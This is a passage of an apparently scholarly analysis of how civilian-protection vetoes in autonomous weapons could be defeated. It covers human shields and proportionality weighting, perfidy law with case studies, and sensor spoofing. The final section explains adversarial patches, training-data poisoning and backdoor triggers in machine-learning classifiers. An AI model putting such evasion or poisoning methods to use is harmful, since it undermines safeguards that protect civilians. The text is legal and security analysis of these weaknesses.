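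These answers depend on why people are there, which a sensor cannot observe. Schmitt wants attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a civilian is not a voluntary shield, and he would never treat a child as one. Haque thinks decisive evidence of a volunteer's intent is hardly ever available. They disagree about the law, but a designer who followed either would normally have the weapon treat everyone it detects near the target as a protected civilian. The exceptions would be cases like a crowd that has answered a public appeal, where people could know the volunteers' purpose even though the weapon's sensors could not detect it.

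### The enemy's breach does not cancel the attacker's duties

Under Article 51(8), a party that faces human shields must still meet all its obligations towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. Lawyers call such a rule non-reciprocal because one side's breach does not release the other. Schmitt explains that the protections belong to individual civilians and not to the parties at war. If a commander chains prisoners to a bridge, his crime does not take away the prisoners' rights.

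Lawyers still debate whether Article 51(8) is customary law and therefore binds the United States and Israel. Israel's Supreme Court has nevertheless held that harm to civilians forced to act as shields must be proportionate, as Haque noted in a 2015 Just Security post.

Under the article, a shielded target can still be attacked, but the attacker must look for feasible ways to reduce the harm and then weigh the remaining harm against the expected military advantage. Schmitt gives the example of a power station with civilians placed around it. A commander who wants to cut the electricity to a military site should consider whether attacking another target would achieve this. If not, he may attack the power station as long as the expected deaths are not excessive.

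A veto that ignored civilians because the enemy had put them there would, however, break Article 51(8).

### How much a shield's life should count

Lawyers who agree that proportionality still applies disagree about how much weight to give a shield's death. When Schmitt wrote, most experts seemed to think that forced shields should count the same as other civilians. He agrees, and found that American targeting doctrine of 2007 appeared to take the same position.

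Others would give harm to human shields less weight when judging whether an attack is proportionate. Under Britain's military manual, the enemy's unlawful activity "may be taken into account" in that judgment. The Israeli legal scholar Yoram Dinstein argues that the test of excessive harm must be relaxed for shields, because a belligerent has no legal power to block a lawful attack by putting civilians in the way. W. Hays Parks, who wrote an influential study of law and air warfare in 1990, argued that if attackers accept extra responsibility for shields, they give the enemy an incentive to expose more civilians.

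Those who would give less weight to the deaths of human shields also point to munitions workers. Most lawyers regard these workers as civilians, but some would give less weight to their deaths inside the factory. The comparison is weak for forced shields, who have not taken a job in the war effort and would leave if they could.

Haque rejects any discount for harm to human shields. He argues that the proportionality rule compares harm to civilians with military advantage, and that the enemy's crime changes neither. A bunker is worth the same to the attacker whether the people beside it were brought there as shields or live nearby, and their deaths are equally bad. He also rejects the idea that blaming the shield user leaves less blame for the attacker. The attacker is still responsible for deciding that the target was worth the civilians' lives, even though the commander who seized them is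 responsible for endangering them.

He answers Parks that only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts in the calculation, which excludes speculation that killing these shields will discourage someone from using others. He also questions how much support the British manual provides, because its wording suggests to him that the passage may be meant for tribunals judging past attacks. A court might allow an officer some leeway afterwards without meaning that other officers should rely on it when planning attacks.

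Schmitt objects to discounting the deaths of human shields for different reasons. Shields are often people who already need special protection, such as women, children and persecuted minorities. He argues that when NATO fought on behalf of the Kosovo Albanians in 1999, it would have been illogical to give their deaths less weight because their persecutors had forced them to act as shields. He also thinks that commanders find it hard enough to weigh deaths against military advantage without having to discount some of the deaths.

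Schmitt does offer advocates of a discount a compromise, in which the attacker would count forced shields in full but could go ahead if it remained uncertain whether the harm would be excessive. This would matter a great deal for a machine, because its estimates will often be uncertain. A collateral damage estimator built on this compromise would fire when its calculation was unclear, whereas the ethical governor treats doubt about a target as a reason to hold fire.

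Few lawyers would ignore forced shields completely, but Schmitt would leave volunteers out of the proportionality calculation because he thinks they take a direct part in hostilities. In a 2006 judgment on targeted killing, Israel's Supreme Court also treated people who voluntarily shield a terrorist organisation as direct participants. Human Rights Watch had disagreed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when between 100 and 250 peace activists travelled there to act as shields. It compared the activists to munitions workers, who contribute to a war indirectly and keep their immunity from attack.

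Schmitt's main argument is that if volunteers count, a party can make a target completely immune by gathering enough of them. But a party can do the same with forced shields, whom he counts in full. His position therefore removes the immunity only when the attacker can show that the shields are there by choice, which will rarely happen under his own presumption.

According to Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016), the retired Air Force general Charles Dunlap agrees that soldiers cannot realistically distinguish forced shields from volunteers, but he concludes that all shields should be discounted. That rule would be simpler for a machine to follow, but it would put people held at gunpoint at greater risk.

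The argument that full protection encourages shielding is plausible but hard to test. *A Chink in the Armor*, a law review note, compares the user of shields to a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine because he occasionally wins, and attributes those wins to the international community's inconsistent response. A veto would make shielding succeed far more regularly. A discount might make shielding less useful to a commander who wants to save his equipment, but it could make it more useful to one who wants the attacker to kill civilians on camera.

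### The Pentagon's change of position

The Pentagon published the first edition of its Law of War Manual in June 2015 and revised it in May and December 2016, according to Newton's *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary*. Haque read the first edition as meaning that harm to human shields could never make an attack disproportionate, no matter how many people died or how little the attacker gained. That rule seemed to include people forced to act as shields and people who did not know they were being used. He warned that it could remove protection from many, perhaps most, civilians in cities like Mosul and Aleppo.

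Dunlap disputed this reading in Just Security's *Human Shields and the DOD Law of War Manual*. He denied that the Manual let American forces kill unlimited numbers of forced shields for a trivial advantage, and argued that the Manual included the necessary precautions. He also argued that Haque's approach would encourage enemies to use more forced shields.

In December 2016 the Pentagon changed the manual to say that commanders must count shields who are not taking a direct part in hostilities as civilians when judging whether an attack would be excessive. *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that commanders must also take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to these shields. This was a large change if Haque's reading of the first edition was correct, but only a clarification if Dunlap's was.

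The revision left the treatment of voluntary shields unclear. A commander may treat the enemy's use of them as "a factor" in assessing an attack, but the Pentagon did not explain how much weight to give it. Haque also found it unclear whether voluntary shielding could count as direct participation in hostilities. On that question, the Manual refers readers to a general discussion of direct participation that does not mention shields.

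At that time the Manual also denied that the law contains any presumption of civilian status. In 2023 the Pentagon introduced a presumption that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A programmer could turn that presumption into a rule for unidentified figures near a target. The voluntary shield "factor" is much harder to code, because somebody would have to choose a number for it.

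### Eight shields and a limit of five

In an invented example, a software veto blocks any strike expected to kill more than five civilians. An enemy commander forces eight civilians to stand around a rocket launcher, and the planned munition would kill all of them. Whether the veto blocks the strike depends on how much weight the software gives each shield.

| Weight of each shield | Deaths as counted by the software | Result | Shields needed to force a refusal |
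|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | Weapon holds fire | 6 |
| Half | 4 | Weapon fires and kills 8 | 11 |
| Zero | 0 | Weapon fires and kills 8 | No number is enough |

The half count works against this commander only until he learns about it. He can then collect three more civilians and make the launcher safe again, which puts eleven people in danger instead of eight. A discount makes shielding harder for someone with few civilians within reach, but it does little against someone who controls a village. The zero count removes his protection altogether by allowing the weapon to kill the whole village.

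Counting each shield as half a civilian is different from forecasting that half the shields will survive. Suppose a smaller warhead would destroy the launcher and give each of the eight civilians an even chance of survival. The expected number of deaths would fall to four, and the weapon could fire with every shield counted in full. Halving the count for the larger warhead also gives a figure of four, but that strike would kill all eight people.

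Leaving only volunteers out of the count could cause another kind of error. If the software misclassified three of the eight forced shields as volunteers, its count would drop to five, which is within the limit, and the weapon would fire and kill all eight.

The law sets no such number. Five deaths might be excessive if the target were a single lookout, but not if it were a launcher about to fire on a crowded town. Schmitt writes that these judgements depend as much on instinct as on calculation. A fixed limit is therefore a policy choice, and an enemy commander who discovers it knows how many civilians he needs to stop an attack. He would need fewer if he could make the sensor detect people who were not there, which would be sensor spoofing.

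### What happened when fighters used shields

In the best-documented cases, human commanders decided whether to attack, so these cases offer only indirect evidence about how shields would affect a weapon's veto. They may also make shielding look less effective than it is, because a strike that kills shields leaves bodies and brings investigators, while often nothing visible happens when shields deter an attack.

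In 1995, according to an indictment by the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, Bosnian Serb soldiers held United Nations peacekeepers at ammunition bunkers, a radar site and a communications centre to protect these places from further NATO air strikes. The tribunal upheld the charge when it reviewed the indictments of the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić. This is good evidence that the soldiers tried to use human shields, but it does not establish whether NATO held back as a result.

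In 1999, Yugoslav forces allegedly concentrated civilians in a military camp in the Kosovo village of Korisa, and NATO air attacks on the camp killed nearly 90 of them. If the civilians were there as shields, they did not prevent the attack. People can deter an attack only if the attacker knows they are present. A weapon with a sensor that could veto the strike might have detected the civilians when the planners had not. That would have saved them, but it would also have given any commander who had put them there the protection he wanted.

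By Schmitt's account, Palestinian fighters used shields extensively during the Israeli operation in the Jenin refugee camp in April 2002. Because of the risk to civilians, Israel sent in ground troops instead of attacking from the air. About 55 Palestinians and 23 Israeli soldiers died. The fighters did not stop the attack, but they made it more dangerous for the Israelis. A force whose drones hold fire might face the same choice between giving up a target and sending soldiers after it.

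Human shields work only against an opponent who cares about civilians, or at least about what others will think. In 1997, rebels in Zaire complained that armed men were firing on them from crowds of fleeing Rwandan refugees. The rebels responded by attacking refugee camps, often slaughtering the people there.

Iraqi irregulars used human shields to attack as well as to escape. A Marine told Human Rights Watch that in 2003 three buses drove towards his unit in al-Shatra, with women and children in the first two to protect the fighters in the third as they advanced. A British officer saw Iraqi forces near Basra herd women and children out of their homes and fire rocket-propelled grenades over their heads. A gun with a strict veto could not have fired back while the families were in the way. The soldiers could still move, take cover or wait for a clear shot, and a machine would need to be able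 to do the same.

In Gaza in November 2006, Hamas radio appealed to women to converge on a mosque in Beit Hanoun, where Israeli forces had trapped a group of militants. The women went in, dressed some of the militants in women's clothes and shielded them as they escaped. This is the clearest of these cases in which shields achieved their purpose, although the BBC's headline on the siege reported that women had been killed. The public appeal is also unusually strong evidence that the shields were volunteers.

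Schmitt cites another Palestinian example that comes closer to exploiting a veto. According to a law review article from 2000, militants often used children as shields because they had learned that Israeli soldiers had orders not to use live ammunition against children. However, a single footnote is weak evidence for what the militants knew, and children could have been at clashes for many other reasons.

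Human rights organisations told Israel's Supreme Court that Israeli soldiers in the West Bank had forced Palestinian residents to walk through buildings that might be booby-trapped. They also alleged that soldiers had placed residents on the porches of houses the soldiers were occupying, to prevent Palestinians from shooting at the soldiers. By the time the court heard the case, the army had banned the use of civilians as "live shields", but the organisations claimed that the practice continued.

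The army argued that a separate "early warning" procedure, in which soldiers asked a local resident to approach a suspect's house and tell the people inside to come out, could prevent bloodshed. In 2005 the court ruled the procedure unlawful even if the resident agreed, partly because consent given to an occupying army may not be free. A person's apparent willingness may therefore prove little, and a sensor that detected a man walking calmly up to a door could not determine whether he had offered to go or was afraid to refuse.

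### Shielding as an excuse

Attackers can also benefit from accusing the other side of using human shields. In *Human Shields* (2017), the lawyer Beth Van Schaack writes that using shields is attractive because it exploits the rules that protect civilians, at the expense of forces that try to obey the law. She adds that attackers now cynically use the ban on shielding to avoid responsibility for civilian deaths.

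The political scientist Neve Gordon and the anthropologist Nicola Perugini brought a similar suspicion to the argument between Haque and Dunlap. Lawyers like Schmitt describe shielding as a tactic of weak parties that cannot otherwise defend themselves against modern weapons, but Gordon and Perugini titled their Just Security essay *Human Shields: The Weapon of the Strong*. They criticised both men for treating shielding as if it had no history. In their view, one has to ask who gets to call civilians "shields" and what the label allows that person to do. An air force that calls the civilians it killed shields, for example, starts to shift the blame for their deaths to someone else.

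Israel's foreign ministry accused Hezbollah of using Lebanese civilians as cover throughout the 2006 war in Lebanon, and published videos and photographs to support the charge. Human Rights Watch later found only a handful of possible cases, apart from Hezbollah's positions near United Nations personnel. It concluded that these did not begin to account for the Lebanese civilians who had died in Israeli attacks.

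In his Just Security response, *Human Shields: The Dialogue Continues*, Dunlap welcomed the essay as a useful contribution from other disciplines. His side of the argument still has force because fighters do use shields, and Human Rights Watch itself collected many of the accounts from Iraq. If critics dismissed every accusation as an excuse, the people who put women and children on those buses would also escape blame. But an attack may still be unlawful when the accusation is true. Under Article 51(8), the attacker must justify the deaths even if the enemy committed a crime by putting the victims there.

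A veto that counts human shields at less than full weight would give officers a reason to report civilians as shields. Suppose the limit is five civilians and each shield counts as half. An officer who wants to attack a house with eight civilians inside could report that the enemy is using them as shields, which would cut the count to four and let the weapon fire. If every civilian counts in full, that report would not change whether the weapon fires.

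## Perfidy: false surrender, civilian dress and misused emblems

In Beit Hanoun, civilian women entered a mosque and dressed militants in women's clothes. A weapon that held fire on those men would have spared lawful targets. The disguise was probably not perfidy, the legal term for treachery in war, because the men seem to have used it only to escape. Perfidy is narrower than the everyday idea of treachery, and it excludes many tricks that could stop a civilian-protection veto from working as intended.

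### What turns a deception into perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) divides perfidy into an act, a belief and an intention. The act must invite an enemy to believe that the law of war protects him or obliges him to protect somebody else, and the deceiver must intend to betray that belief. The deception breaches Article 37 only if it also leads to a death, injury or capture.

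Soldiers commit perfidy, on any reading of the term, if they paint red crosses on a van, drive up to a guarded gate, and shoot and kill the guards who lower their rifles. The soldiers use the crosses to make the guards believe they must not fire, planning to exploit that belief.

With any of three small changes, the story would no longer be a case of perfidy. If the guards let an unmarked van through because it looks like one of their own army's, they are mistaken about whose van it is, not about whether the law protects it. If real medics are driving and one panics at the gate and fires, nobody planned to betray the guards' trust. If the soldiers drive through with a load of ammunition and nobody is harmed, the result that perfidy requires is missing.

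The false belief can also be about the victim's own safety. Henderson and colleagues give the example of an email inviting someone to a meeting with the ICRC so that the senders can ambush him. A veto on firing is more vulnerable to deceptions that seem to create a duty to hold fire, assuming that the law treats fooling a weapon's software like fooling a soldier.

Intent is often the hardest element to prove. According to an analysis on Just Security, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual treats a false claim to legal protection, made to gain a military advantage such as surprise, as the key element. *Perfidious planes?*, a 2026 post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, attributes to Michael Schmitt the view that an attacker who reveals his true status only moments before attacking may still avoid a charge of perfidy, and relies on this view to defend attacks from aircraft that look civilian. The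 idea resembles an old custom at sea, where a warship may fly a false flag if it replaces it with its own before opening fire. But the custom does not let warships pose as hospital ships or as passenger ships carrying civilians. On land, a few moments' notice would help guards very little if they had already let the van come within ten metres.

White, Kwik and Velenczei note in their Lieber Institute article that the United States and Israel also dispute which kinds of harm meet the threshold in Article 37. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* quotes the Pentagon's manual, under which it may be lawful to invite false confidence to capture enemy personnel, whereas the ICRC considers perfidious capture illegal under customary law. The Rome Statute covers treacherous killing and wounding but not capture.

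Article 37 does not cover damage to property, so it gives unmanned weapons very little protection from perfidy. If the van with the false crosses drives up to an unmanned sentry gun, the gun's veto stops it from firing and the soldiers blow it up, they have misused the emblem. But they have not broken Article 37 unless they also kill, injure or capture someone.

### Ruses, emblems, uniforms and plain clothes

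Article 37 expressly permits ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A ruse must not feign legal protection or break any other rule of the law of war. *Permissible Perfidy?* (Dehn, 2008) gives the example of a unit that raises a white flag to delay the enemy while it retreats. This is not perfidy, but it is not a lawful ruse either, because the unit has misused a recognised sign.

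| Rule in Additional Protocol I | Conduct | Harm needed for a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 37(1), perfidy | Feigning legal protection with intent to betray the enemy's trust | Death, injury or capture | Soldiers in a false ambulance shoot the guards who let it approach |
| Article 37(2), ruses | Misleading the enemy without feigning protection or breaking another rule | Not applicable, because ruses are lawful | A dummy tank draws fire |
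| Article 38, emblems | Misusing the red cross, the flag of truce or another recognised protective sign | None | A supply truck displays a red cross to avoid attack |
| Article 39, flags and uniforms | Using those of neutral states at all, or those of the enemy while attacking or to help military operations | None | Soldiers attack in enemy uniform |
| Article 44, distinction from civilians | Failing to stand out from civilians during an attack or the preparations for one | None | A fighter in ordinary clothes walks to an ambush with a hidden rifle |

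Article 38 would give the most legal protection to a weapon's veto on firing, because a breach needs no victim. But it covers only signs that states have recognised internationally, and Dehn concludes that using a fictitious aid organisation's logo does not breach it. A weapon that spared anything resembling an aid convoy could therefore be tricked in a way that Article 38 does not forbid.

Article 39 mostly concerns soldiers who pretend to belong to another army. A soldier in enemy uniform poses as a friend, not a protected person, so he is more likely to fool a system that tells friend from foe than one that holds fire to protect civilians. Lawyers still argue about how far this deception may go. After the Second World War, a court acquitted Otto Skorzeny, a German officer whose men had worn American uniforms, but a commentator cited by the Case Matrix Network, a legal reference site, denies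 that the acquittal can be used as a standard. Feigning protected status with a United Nations uniform, however, is one of Article 37's examples of perfidy.

Article 44 requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing to attack. A fighter who wears jeans to visit his family does not violate it. Fighters who cannot distinguish themselves because of the nature of the hostilities keep their combatant status, and do not commit perfidy by wearing plain clothes, if they carry their arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for it. Henderson and colleagues cite the view that this allowance applies only in exceptional circumstances and very rarely to government forces. A detector could look for an openly carried rifle. A fighter who hid the rifle under a coat might lower the ethical governor's certainty, but would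 also lose this allowance.

In a war between states, military aircraft must carry markings to attack, but Henderson and colleagues find no treaty or custom that requires markings on land vehicles. Any markings a land vehicle carries must not be false. An army that moves ammunition in plain white vans therefore probably breaks none of the rules in the table, even if a classifier labels every van as civilian. The law is less clear if soldiers use such a van to kill. In 2008 a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus, and lawyers later argued in print over whether killing with disguised military equipment is perfidy.

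Henderson and colleagues propose that the law go further and require robots with a broadly human shape to wear something like a uniform in the situations where soldiers must, because a robot that could pass for a civilian would endanger real civilians. They think a robot disguised as a mule would need no markings.

A commander who wants to exploit a veto can therefore often choose a method that carries little legal risk. Plain clothes and plain vans could trigger a veto that recognises ordinary civilians, and they may be lawful as long as his men stay away from an attack, whereas any misuse of a red cross is immediately illegal.

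### A red cross on a supply truck

Galliott and Scholz consider fighters who display something like a red cross to avert an otherwise lawful attack on themselves, and call this "an act of perfidy covered under IHL Article 37". But Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by inviting a false belief in legal protection. If the display averts the attack and nobody is harmed or captured as a result, the fighters have broken Article 38 rather than Article 37.

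Galliott and Scholz could reply that Article 37 does not mention harm in its definition of perfidy, only in the sentence that bans killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy. On that reading, the fighters commit a kind of perfidy that the article does not prohibit. This would seem to fit the category of "simple perfidy" in Sean Watts's *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014). But this defence would justify only the use of the word "perfidy", since the fighters would still not have breached the article.

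The case is harder if the truck delivers shells that kill enemy soldiers the next morning. Henderson and colleagues find no definite requirement that the deceiver be close to the battlefield, only that the deception lead to one of the listed harms. A prosecutor might argue that the deaths resulted from the false cross. But the soldiers who died had not relied on it, and the shells came from an ordinary gun. Henderson and colleagues mention an alternative reading of the article that would require a causal link between the deceptive act and the people who respond to it, which would probably exclude deaths caused by the shells.

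The fighters have acted illegally either way, but the label affects their legal risk. Dehn regards perfidy as a more serious war crime than other misuse of emblems, and points out that not every misuse is a war crime. A commander who paints a cross on a truck therefore runs less legal risk than Galliott and Scholz's statement implies. They concede that many actors ignore the law, and suggest that states could create international protections against countermeasures aimed at MinAI. Such protections could cover the false signals that no existing article forbids.

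### False surrender

A fighter who raises his hands and then shoots the soldiers who come to take him prisoner commits perfidy. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* gives the similar example of a white flag that lures an enemy into the open. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* describes a combatant who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. Arkin's governor calls soldiers to collect the prisoner, which would give a fighter who fakes surrender the chance to attack them.

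Suppose a soldier fakes surrender only to escape. He holds up his empty hands until the drone overhead flies away, then runs back to his unit. He has not broken Article 37, because nobody was harmed. Waving a white flag would have broken Article 38, but empty hands are not an emblem, and it is hard to find a rule in the table that he has broken.

The electronic surrender beacons on MinAI's list raise a similar problem. Unless states recognised the beacons as a protective signal, a fighter who used one to fake surrender would not clearly breach Article 38. He would breach Article 37 only if he used it to kill, injure or capture someone.

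False surrender is also easy to allege and hard to prove afterwards. In 1941 the Australian warship *Sydney* came so close to the disguised German raider *Kormoran* that it lost every tactical advantage, and the Germans sank it. Some people decided that only perfidy could explain such a mistake, and suggested that the Germans had pretended to surrender, feigned a medical emergency or kept a Norwegian flag flying as they opened fire. An Australian commission of inquiry examined these theories in its 2009 report and found no evidence for any of them. Galliott and Scholz want MinAI to log its decisions for later review. A log could help establish what signal a weapon had detected, but not what the sender intended.

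### Why the law protects these signals

The Lieber Code, which the United States issued to its armies in 1863, accepted deception as a necessary part of war but allowed the death penalty for treacherous attempts to injure an enemy, on the grounds that they are very dangerous and hard to guard against. Lawyers now put more weight on the effect on everyone else who depends on protective signals such as the white flag. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that the ban on perfidy exists to keep these signals reliable enough for soldiers to act on, since soldiers who cannot trust a white flag have no safe way to show restraint.

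Jackson mentions a suicide bomber who used an ambulance to get into an Afghan police checkpoint in April 2011 and killed six people. If he belonged to an armed group fighting the government, this is close to a textbook case of perfidy. Police at the next checkpoint would have good reason to stop and search every ambulance, and the delay would harm a patient who was bleeding inside. After a false surrender, a soldier may shoot the next man who puts up his hands. Once the man's comrades hear of it, they have less reason to surrender, and more people die on both sides as the fighting goes on.

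This purpose does not fit well with the requirement of harm. In the invented road example, the real ambulances lose their protection because of the false marks, even if no one dies. Article 38 addresses this problem for recognised emblems, but no equivalent rule protects civilian clothes or raised hands.

Watts attributes the gap to how states have written the rule. He thinks they have codified ever narrower versions of what was once a broad principle of honourable conduct, leaving a legal formula that suits advisers and tribunals better than soldiers. Although the formula is exact, a weapon would lack the information to apply it when deciding whether to fire, because it depends on the deceiver's intent and on what happens after the weapon has held fire.

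### Colombia's hostage rescue, 2008

On 2 July 2008 Colombian commandos and intelligence agents freed 15 hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt, from the FARC guerrillas without bloodshed. In the account Dehn treats as representative, the Colombians persuaded a commander known as César that an aid organisation would fly his captives to another camp. A white helicopter brought agents posing as members of a fictitious organisation and a fake television crew. Dozens of guerrillas stood around the field with their rifles slung across their backs. The agents got the hostages on board along with César and another guerrilla, then overpowered the two men.

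At least one Colombian soldier wore a bib with an emblem that closely resembled the ICRC's. The law forbids such improper use of the emblem in civil wars as well as in wars between states. President Álvaro Uribe admitted the use and apologised, and the government maintained that it had not approved it. Later reports raised the suspicion that the use had been deliberate and official, but who authorised it remained unclear. In August the ICRC publicly deplored the use of the emblem.

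The capture of the two guerrillas is harder to classify. Dehn argues that it meets every element of perfidy because the agents posed as aid workers, whom the guerrillas had no right to attack, and used the guerrillas' trust to take them prisoner. If the agents had flown away with only the hostages, he would regard the false mission, apart from the bib, as a lawful ruse. But Article 37 was written for wars between states, and Henderson and colleagues consider it unclear whether customary law bans perfidious capture. If such capture is allowed, as it may be on the American view, the operation was not prohibited perfidy.

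Few people complained at the time. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the rescue, and the ICRC objected only to the use of its emblem. Dehn suggests that this tolerance might mean that no ban on perfidious capture exists in civil wars, or that people saw the operation as illegal but legitimate. He thinks relaxing the rule at all would be unfortunate because it would put real humanitarian missions at greater risk. An armed group that knew of this rescue would have reason to distrust a white helicopter sent to collect the wounded.

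### The hospital raid in Jenin, 2024

On 30 January 2024 Israeli forces entered the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, and killed three Palestinian men. Israeli and Palestinian officials both said the troops were dressed as civilians and medical staff, according to CNN reporting relayed by Dawn. A surveillance video image published by Good Morning America shows the disguised forces holding weapons in a hallway. Israel said that one of the dead was a Hamas fighter and that the other two, who were brothers, had links to Islamic Jihad.

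Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, told CNN that using such disguises as part of a single attack violates the ban on perfidy. The Intercept (2024) concluded that the forces had probably broken the ban. The Algemeiner's *Desperate Media Accuse Israel of ‘War Crime’ Over Killing of Terrorists* (2024) replied that there was no evidence the three men had taken the soldiers for medics, so the soldiers had not invited the men's confidence.

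This reply is only partly convincing. Article 37 refers to acts that invite confidence, and a doctor's coat can do that even if the target sees through it. But the deaths must also result from the deception. If the disguise only got the soldiers past the hospital entrance, and the three men did not see them until the shooting began, it is less clear that the men died because of misplaced trust.

The team's purpose also matters. Schmitt, in *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (Articles of War, 2024), found that the law of war governed the raid, but that the facts did not show whether the soldiers went in to kill the men or for another purpose. If they planned to capture the men, the dispute over the harm threshold would apply. The raid is still a strong candidate for perfidy, because soldiers feigned civilian and medical status and three men died. Experts told ABC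 News that the final decision belonged to the International Criminal Court. Article 38 would also apply if any of the soldiers wore a red cross or red crescent, but a white coat is not a protected emblem.

Later that year, critics also accused Israeli forces of hiding in a humanitarian aid truck from an American-built pier in Gaza during a hostage rescue. Articles of War's *Israeli Hostage Rescue Mission and Perfidy* (2024) reported that the operation had no apparent connection with the pier and urged commentators to establish the facts before alleging perfidy. The lack of a connection with the pier does not by itself show whether the soldiers used an aid truck.

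### The boat strike in the Caribbean, 2025

On 2 September 2025 an American aircraft attacked a boat that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs, killing 11 people, two of whom survived the first strike and died in a second. In January 2026 the New York Times reporters Savage, Eric Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that, according to officials, the aircraft had civilian-looking paint and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. Several officials separately confirmed its appearance to the Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026). The Pentagon replied that it reviews every aircraft for compliance with the law before using it.

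Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer and general, told the Times that the strike was a war crime under the rules of armed conflict if the paint had tricked the people on board into failing to flee or surrender. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) treated the disguise as a further sign that internal safeguards on American operations were eroding.

The evidence that the disguise deceived anyone is weak. *Perfidious planes?* cites an earlier Times article in which a source said the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft stalking them. Savage and colleagues report that the boat turned back towards Venezuela, apparently after seeing the plane. The aircraft was transmitting a military identity by radio, although the people on the boat probably could not receive it. An air-defence weapon with only a camera might have classified the plane as civilian,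 while one that read the radio signal could have identified it as military.

The analysis on Just Security also rejects the charge of perfidy but does not defend the strike. It argues that the United States was not in an armed conflict with the smugglers, so the ban on perfidy did not apply and the killings violated the victims' right to life. Even if there had been an armed conflict, it considers an intention to deceive unlikely, because American forces could easily have sunk the boat from a marked aircraft. It adds that the target may have been the boat and its cargo rather than the crew, in which case the ban arguably would not apply. That argument is much weaker when the crew are almost certain to die, since an attacker could avoid the ban by claiming to have aimed at the vehicle.

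If there was an armed conflict, the aircraft may still have broken the rule that only properly marked military aircraft can carry out attacks. This charge does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive the crew. But it is also uncertain, because experts disagree about whether the rule applies outside wars between states, and the administration says it was fighting an armed group, not a state.

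## Sensor spoofing: making a machine see protected people or objects

Sensor spoofing means feeding a sensor or classifier false signals so that the system misreads what is there. Some deceptions, such as civilian paint on a military aircraft, can mislead a person as easily as a camera, but others work only on machines. Spoofing could make a civilian-protection veto stop an attack when no civilian, ambulance or surrendering soldier is near the target.

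### Three ways to produce a false reading

An opponent can copy a signal that the system is designed to rely on. The imagined convoy on the contested highway copied transponder codes and digital signatures. The receiver read the codes correctly, and a human clerk who looked them up would have reached the same wrong conclusion about the trucks as the system did.

An adversarial input is a pattern or signal designed to make a machine-learning model misclassify what it senses. A person may take it for graffiti or an ugly print, or not notice it at all. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) gives the example of meaningless-looking patches on uniforms that make a system classify soldiers as civilians, though a person watching the same video would still see soldiers.

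An opponent can also corrupt the data a model learns from, which Kwik calls poisoning. He compares it to insurgents secretly changing a squad's training programme so that the soldiers learn to rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. The most sophisticated version is a backdoor, where the model works normally until its input contains a trigger the opponent chose. In one experiment, researchers poisoned a model that reads numbers so that it classified any number as "8" whenever a single extra pixel appeared in the picture. If an opponent poisoned a veto so that it classified everyone in sunglasses as a civilian, he could issue sunglasses to his troops. Testers would probably miss the backdoor unless they happened to try sunglasses.

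Poisoning requires some access to the data or the model. Kwik argues that military developers are not immune, because labelled pictures of military vehicles are scarce and the usual ways around the shortage give outsiders that access. Developers may use public datasets, adapt existing models or pay other people to label images, as the Pentagon did when it used gig workers for a drone project. These practices create an opportunity for poisoning, but they don't show that anyone has poisoned a weapon.

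### Why a model reacts to patterns that people ignore

Developers train a model to recognise ambulances by giving it many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The model then relies on whatever features predicted the labels in those pictures, which may not be the features a person would use. If most of the ambulances in the training pictures stood outside hospitals, for example, a hospital entrance might make the model more likely to report an ambulance. Relying on such a feature does little harm while it keeps appearing with the object, but an opponent can show the model the feature without the object.

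Some of the features may be too faint for people to notice. Kwik describes an experiment in which researchers altered pictures so slightly that the change was invisible even with the two versions side by side, yet the model completely misclassified the altered ones. He writes that a blizzard makes a soldier more likely to mistake a tractor for a tank, whereas a model might cope with the heaviest snow but fail because of a bumper sticker.

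Changes too small for a person to see are of little use on a battlefield, because a camera may not register them either. Distance, angle, light and the limits of a printer also alter a pattern before it reaches the model. By 2017, several teams were trying to make patterns that would still work despite these distortions.

### The turtle and the stop signs

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed patterns to fool image classifiers across a wide range of simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern on its surface and photographed it 100 times from different positions. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs, something else wrong in 16% and a turtle in only 2%. The classifier reliably recognised a printed turtle without the pattern. A baseball with a pattern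 meant to make the classifier label it an espresso worked less well. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59% of the photographs, something else wrong in 31% and a baseball in 10%.

Kwik reports that the classifier predicted "rifle" with around 90% certainty, which is its confidence in that answer. The 82% is the share of photographs in which it gave that answer. Both figures would matter for a weapon that compares each reading with a threshold and analyses many frames before it fires.

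A turtle classified as a rifle would make a weapon more likely to fire, and someone exploiting a veto wants the opposite. But the team picked "rifle" at random. In simulations with ten objects and 20 randomly chosen labels for each, the classifier gave the intended label in 83% of views on average. The method was not specific to weapons, so the label of a protected object might have worked as well.

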